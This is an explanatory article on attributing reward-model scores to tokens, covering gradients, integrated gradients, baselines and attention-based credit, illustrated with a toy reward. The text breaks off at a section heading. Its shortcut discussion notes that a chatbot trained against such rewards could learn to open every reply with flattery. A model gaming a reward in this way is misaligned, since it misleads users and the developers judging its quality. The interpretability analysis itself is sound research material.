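# Token-level attribution and gradient explanations of reward model scores

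## What does it mean to explain a reward model's score by its words?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number scoring how good the response is. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. They also use the scores to pick the best of several drafts or to filter training data. The score comes without reasons, so when a response of six hundred words gets, say, 3.7, the developer cannot tell from that number whether it reflects the correct answer in the second paragraph or the bulleted list and the cheerful first line.

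Attribution methods try to measure how much each part of a response contributes to its score. They assign a number, called an attribution, to each token (the word or word fragment in which a language model takes in text) or to a longer contiguous span, such as a phrase or a sentence. People usually view attributions as a heat map, with green over text that raised the score and red over text that lowered it. Some methods compute the numbers from gradients, some from the model's attention weights, and some by removing text and scoring what remains. To judge any of these methods, one has to know what kind of number the score is and what a part's "share" of it could be.

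### From text to a single number

Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. A transformer, the usual architecture, turns each token into a vector (its embedding) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, in which each position can draw on the positions before it. The last layer produces one vector per token, the hidden state, which a language model would use to predict the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the conversion: the team took off the layer that predicts tokens and trained the remaining network to output a scalar. The replacement part is the reward head, a single linear layer. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, writes it in essentially this form:

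r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state at the last token (often an end-of-text marker), w a vector of learned weights and b a constant. In the two models that Nadaf examined, h has 4,096 entries. The head is linear, but no entry of h corresponds to a particular word, because the highly nonlinear layers below have already mixed the whole text into h.

One way to attribute a reward model's score to individual tokens is to apply the head at every token instead of only the last, and record how the score changes at each step. These changes add up exactly to the final score. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, took pairs of responses to the same prompt, cut both in half, and measured how often the running score at the cut favoured the better response. Seven standard reward models did so between 48 and 60 percent of the time,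 where chance is 50 percent. On the complete responses, the same models were right 84 to 94 percent of the time. Token-level values can therefore add up exactly to a score and still explain almost nothing about it. Standard training uses only the output at the last token, so the earlier outputs are not trained to be informative. Nikulkov added terms to the training loss that make every intermediate output predict the final score, which raised halfway accuracy to as much as 88.9 percent. However, this produces a different reward model and does not explain the scores of existing ones.

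### Only differences count

Developers train reward models on preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred. (For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and the team trained on every pair within each ranking.) The link from preferences to scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e to the power of a score r turns this into

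P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means the first response wins about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

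averaged over all pairs, with y₁ the preferred response in each. Now add to every score some amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The new gap is

(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

which is the old gap. The loss stays the same whatever c is, and it can be a different amount for every prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only in this way, and show that equivalent rewards also lead to the same best language model under the usual RLHF objective (maximise reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model). The InstructGPT team made use of the freedom: they shifted their scores so that responses written by their own labelers averaged zero.

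A score of 3.7 on its own means very little. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, see this as a particular obstacle to explaining reward models, because most explanation techniques assume an interpretable output. There is no good answer to why a response scored 3.7, but there might be one to why it scored 3.7 when another response to the same prompt scored 1.2.

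The prompt's offset c(x) can carry information about response quality in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled human-rated responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30 percent that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score for other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This subtraction preserves every ranking within a prompt, yet the selected responses got worse for all six open reward models in the core test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six were trained on pairwise preferences, so their offsets had picked up information about quality that the Bradley-Terry loss did not require. A model trained by regression to reproduce absolute ratings has no free offset, since shifting its scores changes its error. For an ordinary preference-trained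 model, the safe reading is that training fixes the gaps between scores within a prompt but leaves their overall level unconstrained.

### Compared with what?

The standard definition of attribution solves part of this problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of a network's output F at an input (x₁, …, xₙ) as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ relative to a baseline, a neutral second input. For an image the baseline might be solid black, and for text a row of zero vectors. They justify using a baseline by arguing that when people blame something on a cause, they tacitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause, and the baseline represents the cause's absence. They also want the attributions to satisfy completeness, which means that a₁ + … + aₙ equals the output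 at the real input minus the output at the baseline.

If the baseline for a preference-trained reward model keeps the prompt and neutralises only the response, the method divides r(x, y) − r(x, y′) among the words, where y′ is the neutral response. The arbitrary offset c(x) cancels in this difference, just as it does in the loss. If a method divides the raw score instead, or blanks out the prompt as well, the offset does not cancel and becomes part of some words' attributions.

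### Sensitive to, made up of, changed by

Suppose the heat map shows the word "Canberra" in deep green. The same colour could mean three different things. It could mean that the score is sensitive to the word, so that a slight change in its embedding would move the score a lot. It could mean that the word contributed a certain number of the points the response earned. Or it could mean that the score would change if the writer changed the word.

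Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and decomposition with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers, which a network labels "rooster". A sensitivity map highlights the flowers because altering those pixels could uncover more of the bird and raise the score, even though the flowers aren't the reason for the label. A map that decomposes the score itself highlights the red comb and wattle. They made the same comparison with a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. For a post classified as medicine, both maps highlighted "sickness" and "discomfort", but only the decomposition marked "astronaut" and "shuttle" as evidence against that label. Their sensitivity measure uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it.

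The direct way to find out what would change a response's score is to write other versions of it and score them. A counterfactual edit is a fluent rewrite that changes one feature of a response and keeps the rest as constant as possible. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a student asks for advice about school exams. Making the higher-scoring response vaguer lowered its score but kept it above the other response's, while making it recommend cheating meant the other response scored higher. They require well-formed rewrites rather than random swaps of words or characters, because a score for garbled text is hard to interpret.

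Nadaf's results suggest that even an exact decomposition of a score may not predict the effect of a change. Because the reward head is linear, the score is an exact sum of contributions from the network's internal components. Nadaf computed those contributions for two widely used reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, on about 695 preference pairs each, and compared them with how the score changed when he swapped a component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. These components are attention and feed-forward layers, not words, so the numbers do not carry over to heat maps of text.

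### A reward small enough to see through

Part of the trouble has nothing to do with neural networks being opaque, and an invented reward shows this. Let the prompt be "What is the capital of Australia?" and let a response consist of up to three spans: an opener ("Great question!"), a correct answer ("The capital is Canberra.") and a restatement ("So Canberra is the city you want."). Write a, b and c for the three, each 1 if the span is present and 0 if it is absent. The reward is

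r = a + 4(1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)).

The product (1 − b)(1 − c) is 1 when the answer and the restatement are both missing, and 0 otherwise. So the opener is worth one point, and giving the right answer at least once is worth four.

| Opener (a) | Answer (b) | Restatement (c) | Score (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
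| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The full response scores 5 and the empty one 0. (The Bradley-Terry loss would allow adding 7 to every row, which would make the scores 12 and 7, still 5 apart.) The opener accounts for one of the 5 points, since it adds 1 in every combination. The other four could be credited entirely to the answer, entirely to the restatement, or evenly to both, and each choice satisfies completeness with the empty response as baseline. Although the table fully describes this reward on whole spans, it does not determine how to divide those four points, so a further rule is needed. The same problem arises in real responses whenever they state a result in the working and again in the conclusion.

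The formula also accepts values between 0 and 1, which represent a span as partly present. No actual response contains a partly present span, but gradient methods depend on these values.

### Faithful, or merely convincing

A heat map that put all four points on "The capital is Canberra." would strike most readers as right, because they would have put the points there themselves. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls this plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did or, for a reward model, what its score depends on. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a judge who relies on software that predicts reoffending and believes the explanation that comes with the prediction. The judge may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation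 than with none.

Faithfulness matters most when the model is doing something its developers did not intend, and the first of the two main uses of attribution is finding shortcuts of this kind. A shortcut is a surface feature that a reward model scores in place of the quality it was meant to judge, such as the phrase "Great question!", which earns a point in the toy reward. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, markers of confidence and template-like phrases among the features that reward models tend to pick up, and it warns that training a language model against such a reward can amplify them. For example, a chatbot trained on the toy reward could learn to open every reply with "Great question!"

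*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated features at once, including length, flattery and expressed confidence, each of which carries some real signal about quality. It cites 2025 work by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of suppressing the length preference lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. It is therefore not enough to know that a reward model likes long answers; we also need to know which parts of a given response raised the score. Attribution is better suited to this than a correlation across a dataset, at least for shortcuts that appear in a particular place, such as an opening phrase. Length has no such location. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) measures it by counting the characters in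 the whole response, and it is hard to say which words a heat map should colour.

Attributions can also be used in training, without a human reading them. In ordinary RLHF with a reward model, the model gives one score at the end of the response, and the training algorithm has to work out which of several hundred tokens deserve the credit. A dense reward provides a signal for each token or span. Collecting human labels in that much detail is prohibitively expensive, so Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, derive the signal from an existing reward model. They define a token's attribution as the change in reward when a neutral filler token replaces it, estimate it for all tokens at once from gradients, and use the results to weight the reward each token receives in training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does something similar with a language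 model acting as judge, spreading the reward for its verdict over the tokens that most influenced it. The training algorithm uses these attributions as given and can't question a strange result the way a developer looking for shortcuts could question a strange heat map.

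## How do gradients divide a score among tokens?

A reward model first converts each token into an embedding, then computes the score from numbers that can vary smoothly. We can therefore shift the embedding of "Canberra" by one percent, which we can't do to the word itself, and calculate how fast the score changes. Gradient methods build on that calculation.

Write eᵢ for the embedding of the i-th token and r(E) for the score as a function of all the embeddings E. The gradient for token i,

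gᵢ = ∂r/∂eᵢ,

is a vector with as many entries as eᵢ. If eᵢ moves by a small step δ, the score changes by about gᵢ · δ, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains networks, produces the gradients of all tokens together: a forward pass computes the score and one backward pass computes every gᵢ. This is cheap. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, timed one example on a workstation graphics card at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 for the backward pass.

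A heat map needs one number per token, but gᵢ can have thousands of entries. One option is to use the length of gᵢ. Liu and colleagues prove that this is the largest change in the output, per unit of distance, that a tiny shift of the embedding could cause. The length measures only sensitivity and has no sign. A signed number requires choosing a direction for the shift, and the natural choice is towards whatever would replace the token if it were absent.

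### Replacing one token

The attribution that Wu and colleagues use, with e∅ for the embedding of their neutral filler token, is

Iᵢ = r(E) − r(E with eᵢ replaced by e∅).

Measuring this directly takes one extra forward pass per token, so 400 passes for a response of 400 tokens. To avoid that, they use a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the score as a straight line around the actual input. Moving eᵢ to e∅ is a step of e∅ − eᵢ, so the score after the replacement is about r(E) + gᵢ · (e∅ − eᵢ). Subtracting this from r(E) gives

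Iᵢ ≈ gᵢ · (eᵢ − e∅).

All the gᵢ come from the same backward pass, so the whole response costs one forward and one backward pass, however long it is.

A common variant, gradient times input, leaves out the filler and uses gᵢ · eᵢ. This is equivalent to using the zero vector as the baseline e∅, so gᵢ · eᵢ estimates the effect of setting the token's embedding to all zeros. *Grad2Reward* applies gradient times input to the log-probability of the judge's verdict, then uses a softmax to turn the results into positive shares that sum to 1.

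The estimate is accurate for small steps, but swapping one word for another is a large step, over which the score may curve or flatten. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Moving from a baseline of 0 to x = 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. A reward that increases with politeness up to some level and then levels off would behave the same way for any very polite response.

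Gradients fail in another way on the toy reward from the previous section, r = a + 4(1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)). Its derivatives are 1 for the opener, 4(1 − c) for the answer and 4(1 − b) for the restatement. In the full response a, b and c are all 1, so the gradients are 1, 0 and 0. The baseline is the empty response, so multiplying by input minus baseline changes nothing, and the attributions are (1, 0, 0). These values give the exact effect of deleting any one span, because the formula is linear in each span taken separately. Deleting only the answer or only the restatement does leave the score at 5. But the attributions account for only 1 of the 5 points, and a developer looking at this heat map would conclude that the score depends on "Great question!" and not on Canberra.

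### Integrating along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, address this by measuring the gradient at many points between the baseline and the real input. Let E′ be the baseline embeddings. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point E′ + α(E − E′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the response. The attribution of token i is

Aᵢ = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(E′ + α(E − E′)) dα,

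which is the same product as before, with the gradient at the real input replaced by the average gradient along the line. The original definition gives a separate number for every dimension of the embedding. Single dimensions rarely mean anything to a reader, so the usual practice with text is to add them up, which the dot product already does here.

To prove completeness, let φ(α) be the score at the point α on the line, so that φ(0) is the score of the baseline and φ(1) the score of the response. By the chain rule, the rate at which φ changes is the sum over tokens of (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · gᵢ, with each gradient taken at that point. Integrating the rate from 0 to 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and integrating the sum gives A₁ + … + Aₙ. The attributions therefore sum to r(E) − r(E′). Isolated kinks, like the one in the example above, do not invalidate the proof.

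In the toy reward, the line from the empty to the full response runs through the points (α, α, α). The gradient for the opener is 1 at every point. The gradient for the answer is 4(1 − α), which starts at 4, when neither statement of the answer is present, and falls to 0 as the restatement makes it redundant. The gradients for the answer and the restatement both average 2. The attributions are therefore (1, 2, 2), which sum to 5.

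A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

Aᵢ ≈ (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σ gᵢ(E′ + (k/m)(E − E′)), for k = 1, …, m.

With m = 10 steps, the toy attributions are (1, 1.8, 1.8), which sum to 8 percent less than the full 5 points. With m = 20, they are (1, 1.9, 1.9), and the shortfall is 4 percent. Completeness therefore also serves as an error check. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 percent, and they recommend adding steps until it does. For a translation system, they needed between 100 and 1,000. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so integrated gradients take tens to hundreds of times as much computation as the one-step estimate.

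Completeness doesn't determine how the four points are split, because every path from the baseline to the input satisfies it. A path that adds the whole answer and then the restatement gives (1, 4, 0), and the opposite order gives (1, 0, 4). Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, which requires two inputs to get equal credit if they have equal values and swapping them never changes the output. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. Economists had used the same formula since the 1970s to divide the cost of a joint project. Shapley values, which average over every order of adding the spans, also treat equal inputs equally. The even split is a fairness convention and doesn't predict the effect of edits. It gives the answer 2 points, but deleting the answer from the toy response leaves the score unchanged.

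Integrated gradients are zero whenever the path from baseline to input stays inside a flat region. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) calls this a defect, but in its worked example the output is 0 at the baseline, at the input and everywhere in between. The attributions should therefore total zero, because there is no difference in output to divide among the tokens.

### Two responses of different lengths

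Only differences between a preference-trained model's rewards are meaningful, so a developer will often want to know why response y₁ scored higher than response y₂. When the two have the same number of tokens, y₂ can serve as the baseline for y₁. If they differ in a single token, eᵢ − e′ᵢ is zero for every other token, so by completeness, that token receives the entire reward gap.

Most pairs differ in length, and then there is no straight line between them. Padding out the shorter response would match the seventh token of one with the seventh token of the other, which makes little sense once a single inserted word has shifted everything after it. The way around this is to give each response its own blank version. Keep the prompt in place, replace the n₁ tokens of y₁ with n₁ fillers, do the same with the n₂ tokens of y₂, and attribute each response separately. Integrated gradients are linear,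 meaning that the attributions for a difference of two functions are the differences of their attributions. The tokens of y₁ therefore enter with a plus sign and those of y₂ with a minus sign. Completeness for each response then gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = (sum over y₁) − (sum over y₂) + (r(x, blank₁) − r(x, blank₂)).

To illustrate the last term with invented numbers, suppose y₁ has 40 tokens and scores 3.1, while its blank version scores −0.9. Suppose y₂ has 12 tokens and scores 1.2, while its blank version scores −1.6. The tokens of y₁ then share 4.0 points and those of y₂ share 2.8, a difference of 1.2, but the responses' scores differ by 1.9. The remaining 0.7 is the last term, the difference between the scores of 40 filler tokens and 12 filler tokens, and it is not attributed to any token in either response. Developers should report it next to the heat map, because it may be the only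 place where a preference for length shows up separately. The prompt's arbitrary offset cancels out of every term.

Nadaf's decomposition by internal components avoids the problem, but it does not divide the score among words. It has one contribution from the embeddings and two from each layer. A model with L layers therefore has 2L + 1 contributions for any response, so a developer can compare two responses by subtracting their matching contributions.

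### What counts as blank

Every attribution above depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline in the toy reward is a response that already contains the restatement. The full response then scores only 1 point higher, and integrated gradients give (1, 0, 0), which correctly describes the change from this new baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues say that a good baseline should produce an output near zero and contain no signal. The near-zero condition makes sense for a classifier, where an output of zero means that the network detects no evidence of the class. It does not apply to a reward model trained on preferences, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. Only the second condition remains, and at least four kinds of text baseline are candidates for meeting it.

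The original recommendation for the baseline was the zero vector. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance, but it acknowledges that no valid text has such an embedding. The average of all embeddings in the vocabulary has the same drawback. Wu and colleagues prefer the padding token, which normally fills unused space when texts of unequal length share a batch. It has a real embedding and almost never occurs inside a response, so it adds little content. It also worked better than the alternatives in their training runs. They warn against using the end-of-response marker because a reward model judges partly whether a response is complete.

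Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using a mask token as the baseline instead. BERT and similar models learn language by filling in masked words, but their padding token is not trained, so its embedding might be close to that of a meaningful word. He tested this on three such models, each trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative on three datasets. The test hides the fifth of the words with the highest attributions and measures how far the log-probability of the model's prediction falls. A larger fall means the attributions found words that mattered more. Switching the baseline from padding to mask improved integrated gradients in all nine combinations. For DistilBERT on the SST2 dataset, the average change in log-probability went from −0.95 to −1.96. The choice of baseline can therefore matter about as much as the choice of method. Enguehard's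 argument applies less to the padding token in Wu and colleagues' tests, because the Qwen models also use that token to mark boundaries between documents, so it does get trained.

Averaging over many baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) describes one such method, Expected Gradients, which draws baselines from a reference distribution, usually the data itself. *FRInGe* instead proposes defining "no information" by the output, as the state in which a classifier's prediction is most uncertain. A reward model outputs a single score, which has no such state, so the idea doesn't obviously transfer.

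### Inputs no text could produce

With any of these baselines, the points along the line are blends. At one point, for example, the input is 30 percent "Canberra" and 70 percent filler, with every other token blended in the same proportion. The model was never trained on such inputs, but almost all the gradients in the integral are measured at them.

A small change to the toy reward shows what can go wrong. Replace c with c²:

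r = a + 4(1 − (1 − b)(1 − c²)).

Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, every actual response keeps the same score. But the average gradient for the answer is now the average of 4(1 − α²) over the line, which is 8/3, and the average for the restatement is 4/3. The attributions change from (1, 2, 2) to (1, 2.67, 1.33), which still sum to 5 and so pass the completeness check. Two reward models can therefore agree on every text and still have different integrated gradients, because preference data doesn't directly constrain how a model behaves on inputs that lie between actual words.

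Liu and colleagues examined gradients along the path in LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small open language model. They gave it a sentence that leads it to describe a person as "liberal", and attributed the raw score for that word. The plain gradient was longest at "Columbia", while integrated gradients from a zero baseline put most of the weight on the first few tokens of the sentence. When α was around 0.01 and the input was nearly blank, the gradients were large at the start of the text and fell off roughly exponentially. They explain this by attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to direct much of their attention to the earliest positions regardless of the text there. Halfway along the path, words like "and" often had the largest gradients. They conclude that integrated gradients perform poorly for large language models, while taking about 20 times as much computation.

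One example can't establish that, especially when the argument against the heat map relies partly on "Columbia" being the word a human would pick. Their benchmark is better evidence. For each of six open models, they attributed the last word of a passage to the words before it, blanked out the top-attributed 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens, and summarised the drop in the last word's log-probability. The table gives their results on LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages whose last word is hard to guess without the full context. More negative values are better.

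| Model | Integrated gradients, tokens zeroed | Gradient times input, tokens zeroed | Integrated gradients, tokens padded | Gradient times input, tokens padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
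| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

Integrated gradients do clearly worse than gradient times input on LLaMA and about equally well on Qwen. On Gemma, they look much worse when the test sets tokens to zero but no worse when it uses padding. With the German-to-English translation task included and tokens set to zero, integrated gradients did worse in six of twelve comparisons, about the same in five, and better in one (Gemma-3 4B on translation), where they also beat all the new methods the paper proposes. The extra computation therefore did not improve results for most models, which is a real criticism but a milder one than "performs poorly".

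Two choices in the benchmark probably put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. It used 20 steps, the bottom of the recommended range, with the first point at α = 0.05, so it sampled any steep stretch near the baseline very coarsely. It also scored each token by the length of its attribution vector rather than the sum of the entries. Lengths have no sign and do not satisfy completeness, so entries that should cancel increase the score instead.

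*GrAInS* (2025), by contrast, found integrated gradients more reliable than either plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, for both language models and vision-language models. It uses attributions to find influential tokens, then uses those tokens to build vectors that steer a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations.

None of these experiments used a reward model. The attention-sink explanation concerns the body of the transformer, not its output layer, so a reward model built on the same network could well have the same problem. Keeping the prompt intact may reduce the problem, because the earliest positions then hold real tokens along the whole path and only the response starts from the baseline.

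### Staying close to real words

If blended embeddings are the problem, one remedy is to route the path near real words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, start at the input word and search its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for a suitable next point. They adjust that neighbour's embedding so that every dimension keeps moving steadily towards the baseline, then repeat the search from there. The resulting points lie close to real words, but not exactly on them. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead marks evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for vocabulary words near each.

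With a padding baseline, Sanyal and Ren's method beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of sentiment classifier and dataset, and people ranked its highlights as better justifications. But closeness to real words explains little of the gain. Its correlation with attribution quality averaged only 0.32 and ranged from 1.00 down to −0.68 across the nine combinations. Adding stops also increased the completeness error, because it made the path longer instead of finer. To reduce the error, they had to insert midpoints between the stops, and three rounds of this cut it from 4.9 to 1.9 percent.

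Enguehard then reran the comparison with a mask baseline, and the straight line beat the word-by-word path in all nine combinations. The word-by-word path seems to have been compensating for a poor baseline. He also points out that a path past real words can still produce nonsense, because all the words of a sentence change at once and the intermediate words may not make sense together.

His own variant, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence as written. It did better than ordinary integrated gradients in most of his tests, but it is slow because it needs a separate path for every word. Explaining 2,000 long film reviews took around five days on one graphics card.

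Much of that work looks unnecessary. By completeness, which Enguehard himself states for a single word's path, the attributions of the word's dimensions sum to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. Before he rescales the results, a word's sequential attribution is therefore exactly its leave-one-out score, which takes one forward pass and no gradients to compute. This also gives the method an advantage in his tests, which hide words and measure the effect on the output. On the toy reward, the sequential version gives (1, 0, 0), so moving one word at a time brings back the redundancy problem that integration was meant to solve.

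### A mask the model has learned

The other remedy is to change the model so that it learns an input that means "nothing here". Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, using Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. The model is trained to restore text in which a mask token has replaced a random share of the words, from none to all, so it has practice with everything from an intact passage to a fully masked one. They compute integrated gradients from the mask embedding. They argue that ordinary autoregressive models, which are trained only to predict the next token, have no comparable baseline because they never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information.

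Training the model on masked text deals with the two ends of the path better than the other options do. The blends between them remain unfamiliar, because training replaces whole tokens. Each position holds either the mask or a word, never 30 percent of one and 70 percent of the other. It therefore does not follow that the whole path is made up of states from training, as Madsen and colleagues describe it, and the example with c² applies to this model as well. A learned mask does make it much more trustworthy to test a word directly by masking it and rescoring the text, since the model has been trained on inputs of that kind.

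Most reward models start from autoregressive language models, which have no mask token. A developer could add one and mask random parts of the responses during preference training, but the attributions would then explain the retrained model rather than the original, as with Nikulkov's extra loss terms.

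## What do attention weights say about a reward?

A transformer reward model already computes attention weights while scoring a response, so they don't require the baseline and tens of backward passes that integrated gradients need. In each layer, the token weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they are easily mistaken for shares of the score.

### Dividing the score by attention

Attention is the step in which one position of a transformer draws on others. In the last layer, only the final token's position matters, since the reward head reads nothing else. The layer computes a query vector q from the final token's current state, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from the state at every position j. The weight on position j is

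αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d),

where d is the number of entries in a key, and the output is the weighted sum α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ. Each layer runs several such computations side by side, called attention heads (unrelated to the reward head). It adds their combined output to the final token's previous state, and a feed-forward network then processes the result.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn these weights into a rule called Attention Based Credit (ABC). They average the final token's last-layer weights over the attention heads, drop the prompt tokens, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and multiply by the score. With ᾱᵢ for the averaged and rescaled weight,

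credit of token i = ᾱᵢ · r(x, y).

ABC is meant to provide a dense reward with almost no extra computation. Language models trained with it reached high rewards faster than those trained with ordinary RLHF, but this does not show whether the credits describe the score correctly.

The toy reward has no attention layer, so this example assumes attention weights of 0.5 for "Great question!", 0.3 for the answer and 0.2 for the restatement. Multiplying each weight by the full response's score of 5 gives credits of 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0. "Great question!" gets half the credit, although it adds only 1 point to the score.

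The credits sum to 5, but 5 is the raw score, not a difference from a baseline. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but it changes the credits. Adding 7 turns them into 6, 3.6 and 2.4. Subtracting 6 instead gives a score of −1 and credits of −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, so every span appears to have lowered the score. The sign of an ABC credit therefore depends on an arbitrary offset when the reward model is trained on preferences. One of Chan and colleagues' three tasks avoids this problem because its reward comes from a film-review classifier, where a score of zero means even odds of a positive or negative review.

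### What the weights leave out

Since no weight is negative, all the credits in a response have the same sign. A rude sentence in an otherwise excellent answer gets positive credit, and the more weight it has, the more credit it gets. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a method with signed attributions could do better but would need more computation. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a task that rewards positive film reviews. The response calls some scenes "initially disturbing to sit through" and ends by praising a "deeply powerful and moving story". ABC gave no negative credit to the first phrase and put much of the reward on the final full stop.

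The rule also ignores the vector that each attention weight multiplies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) rewrites the output of an attention head as a sum of terms αⱼ f(xⱼ), where xⱼ is the state at position j and f applies the head's value and output transformations. In a simplified model where a single attention head feeds the reward head directly, position j adds αⱼ (w · f(xⱼ)) to the score, where w is the reward head's weight vector. With the same attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, if w · f(xⱼ) is 2, 10 and 5, the contributions are 1, 3 and 1. If w · f(xⱼ) is −2, 16 and 6 instead, they are −1, 4.8 and 1.2. The score is 5 in both cases, so ABC assigns 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0 each time.

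For the same reason, ABC can't distinguish two reward heads on the same network. If one head scored only politeness and another only accuracy, the attention weights would be identical, and "Great question!" would get half the credit for the accuracy score.

Nadaf counts the attention in a real last layer as just one of 65 components that add directly to the score in a 32-layer model.

Before the last layer, earlier layers have already mixed information from preceding tokens into the state at each position. The attention weight on a full stop could therefore reflect the whole sentence it ends, and the weight doesn't show which words in it mattered. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, examined this in a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each token in turn and compared the effect on the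 prediction with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but only 0.29 in the last, and slightly negative in the third and fourth.

Attention sinks, which Liu and colleagues blamed for large gradients at the start of a text, are a further problem. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines them as tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry little information. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes them to the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. Even when no earlier token is relevant, the weight must go to some token, and the first is always available. The model can make this harmless by giving the sink a short value vector, so that even a large weight adds almost nothing to the attention output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter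 than those of other tokens.

ABC drops the first token along with the prompt. Averaging before rescaling also helps, because an attention head with 95 percent of its weight on the first token contributes only the remaining 5 percent to the average for the other tokens. Reducing the influence of these heads is useful because *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in deeper layers, the heads with the most weight on the first token tended to be the ones a model could best do without. But sinks also occur later in the text. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found them at full stops, colons and line breaks. Bulleted lists contain many colons and line breaks, so an ABC heat map could make it look as though the reward model scores lists higher when those tokens are only sinks. The attention weight alone isn't enough to tell whether the full stop in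 Cao and colleagues' example is a sink or holds a summary of the review.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

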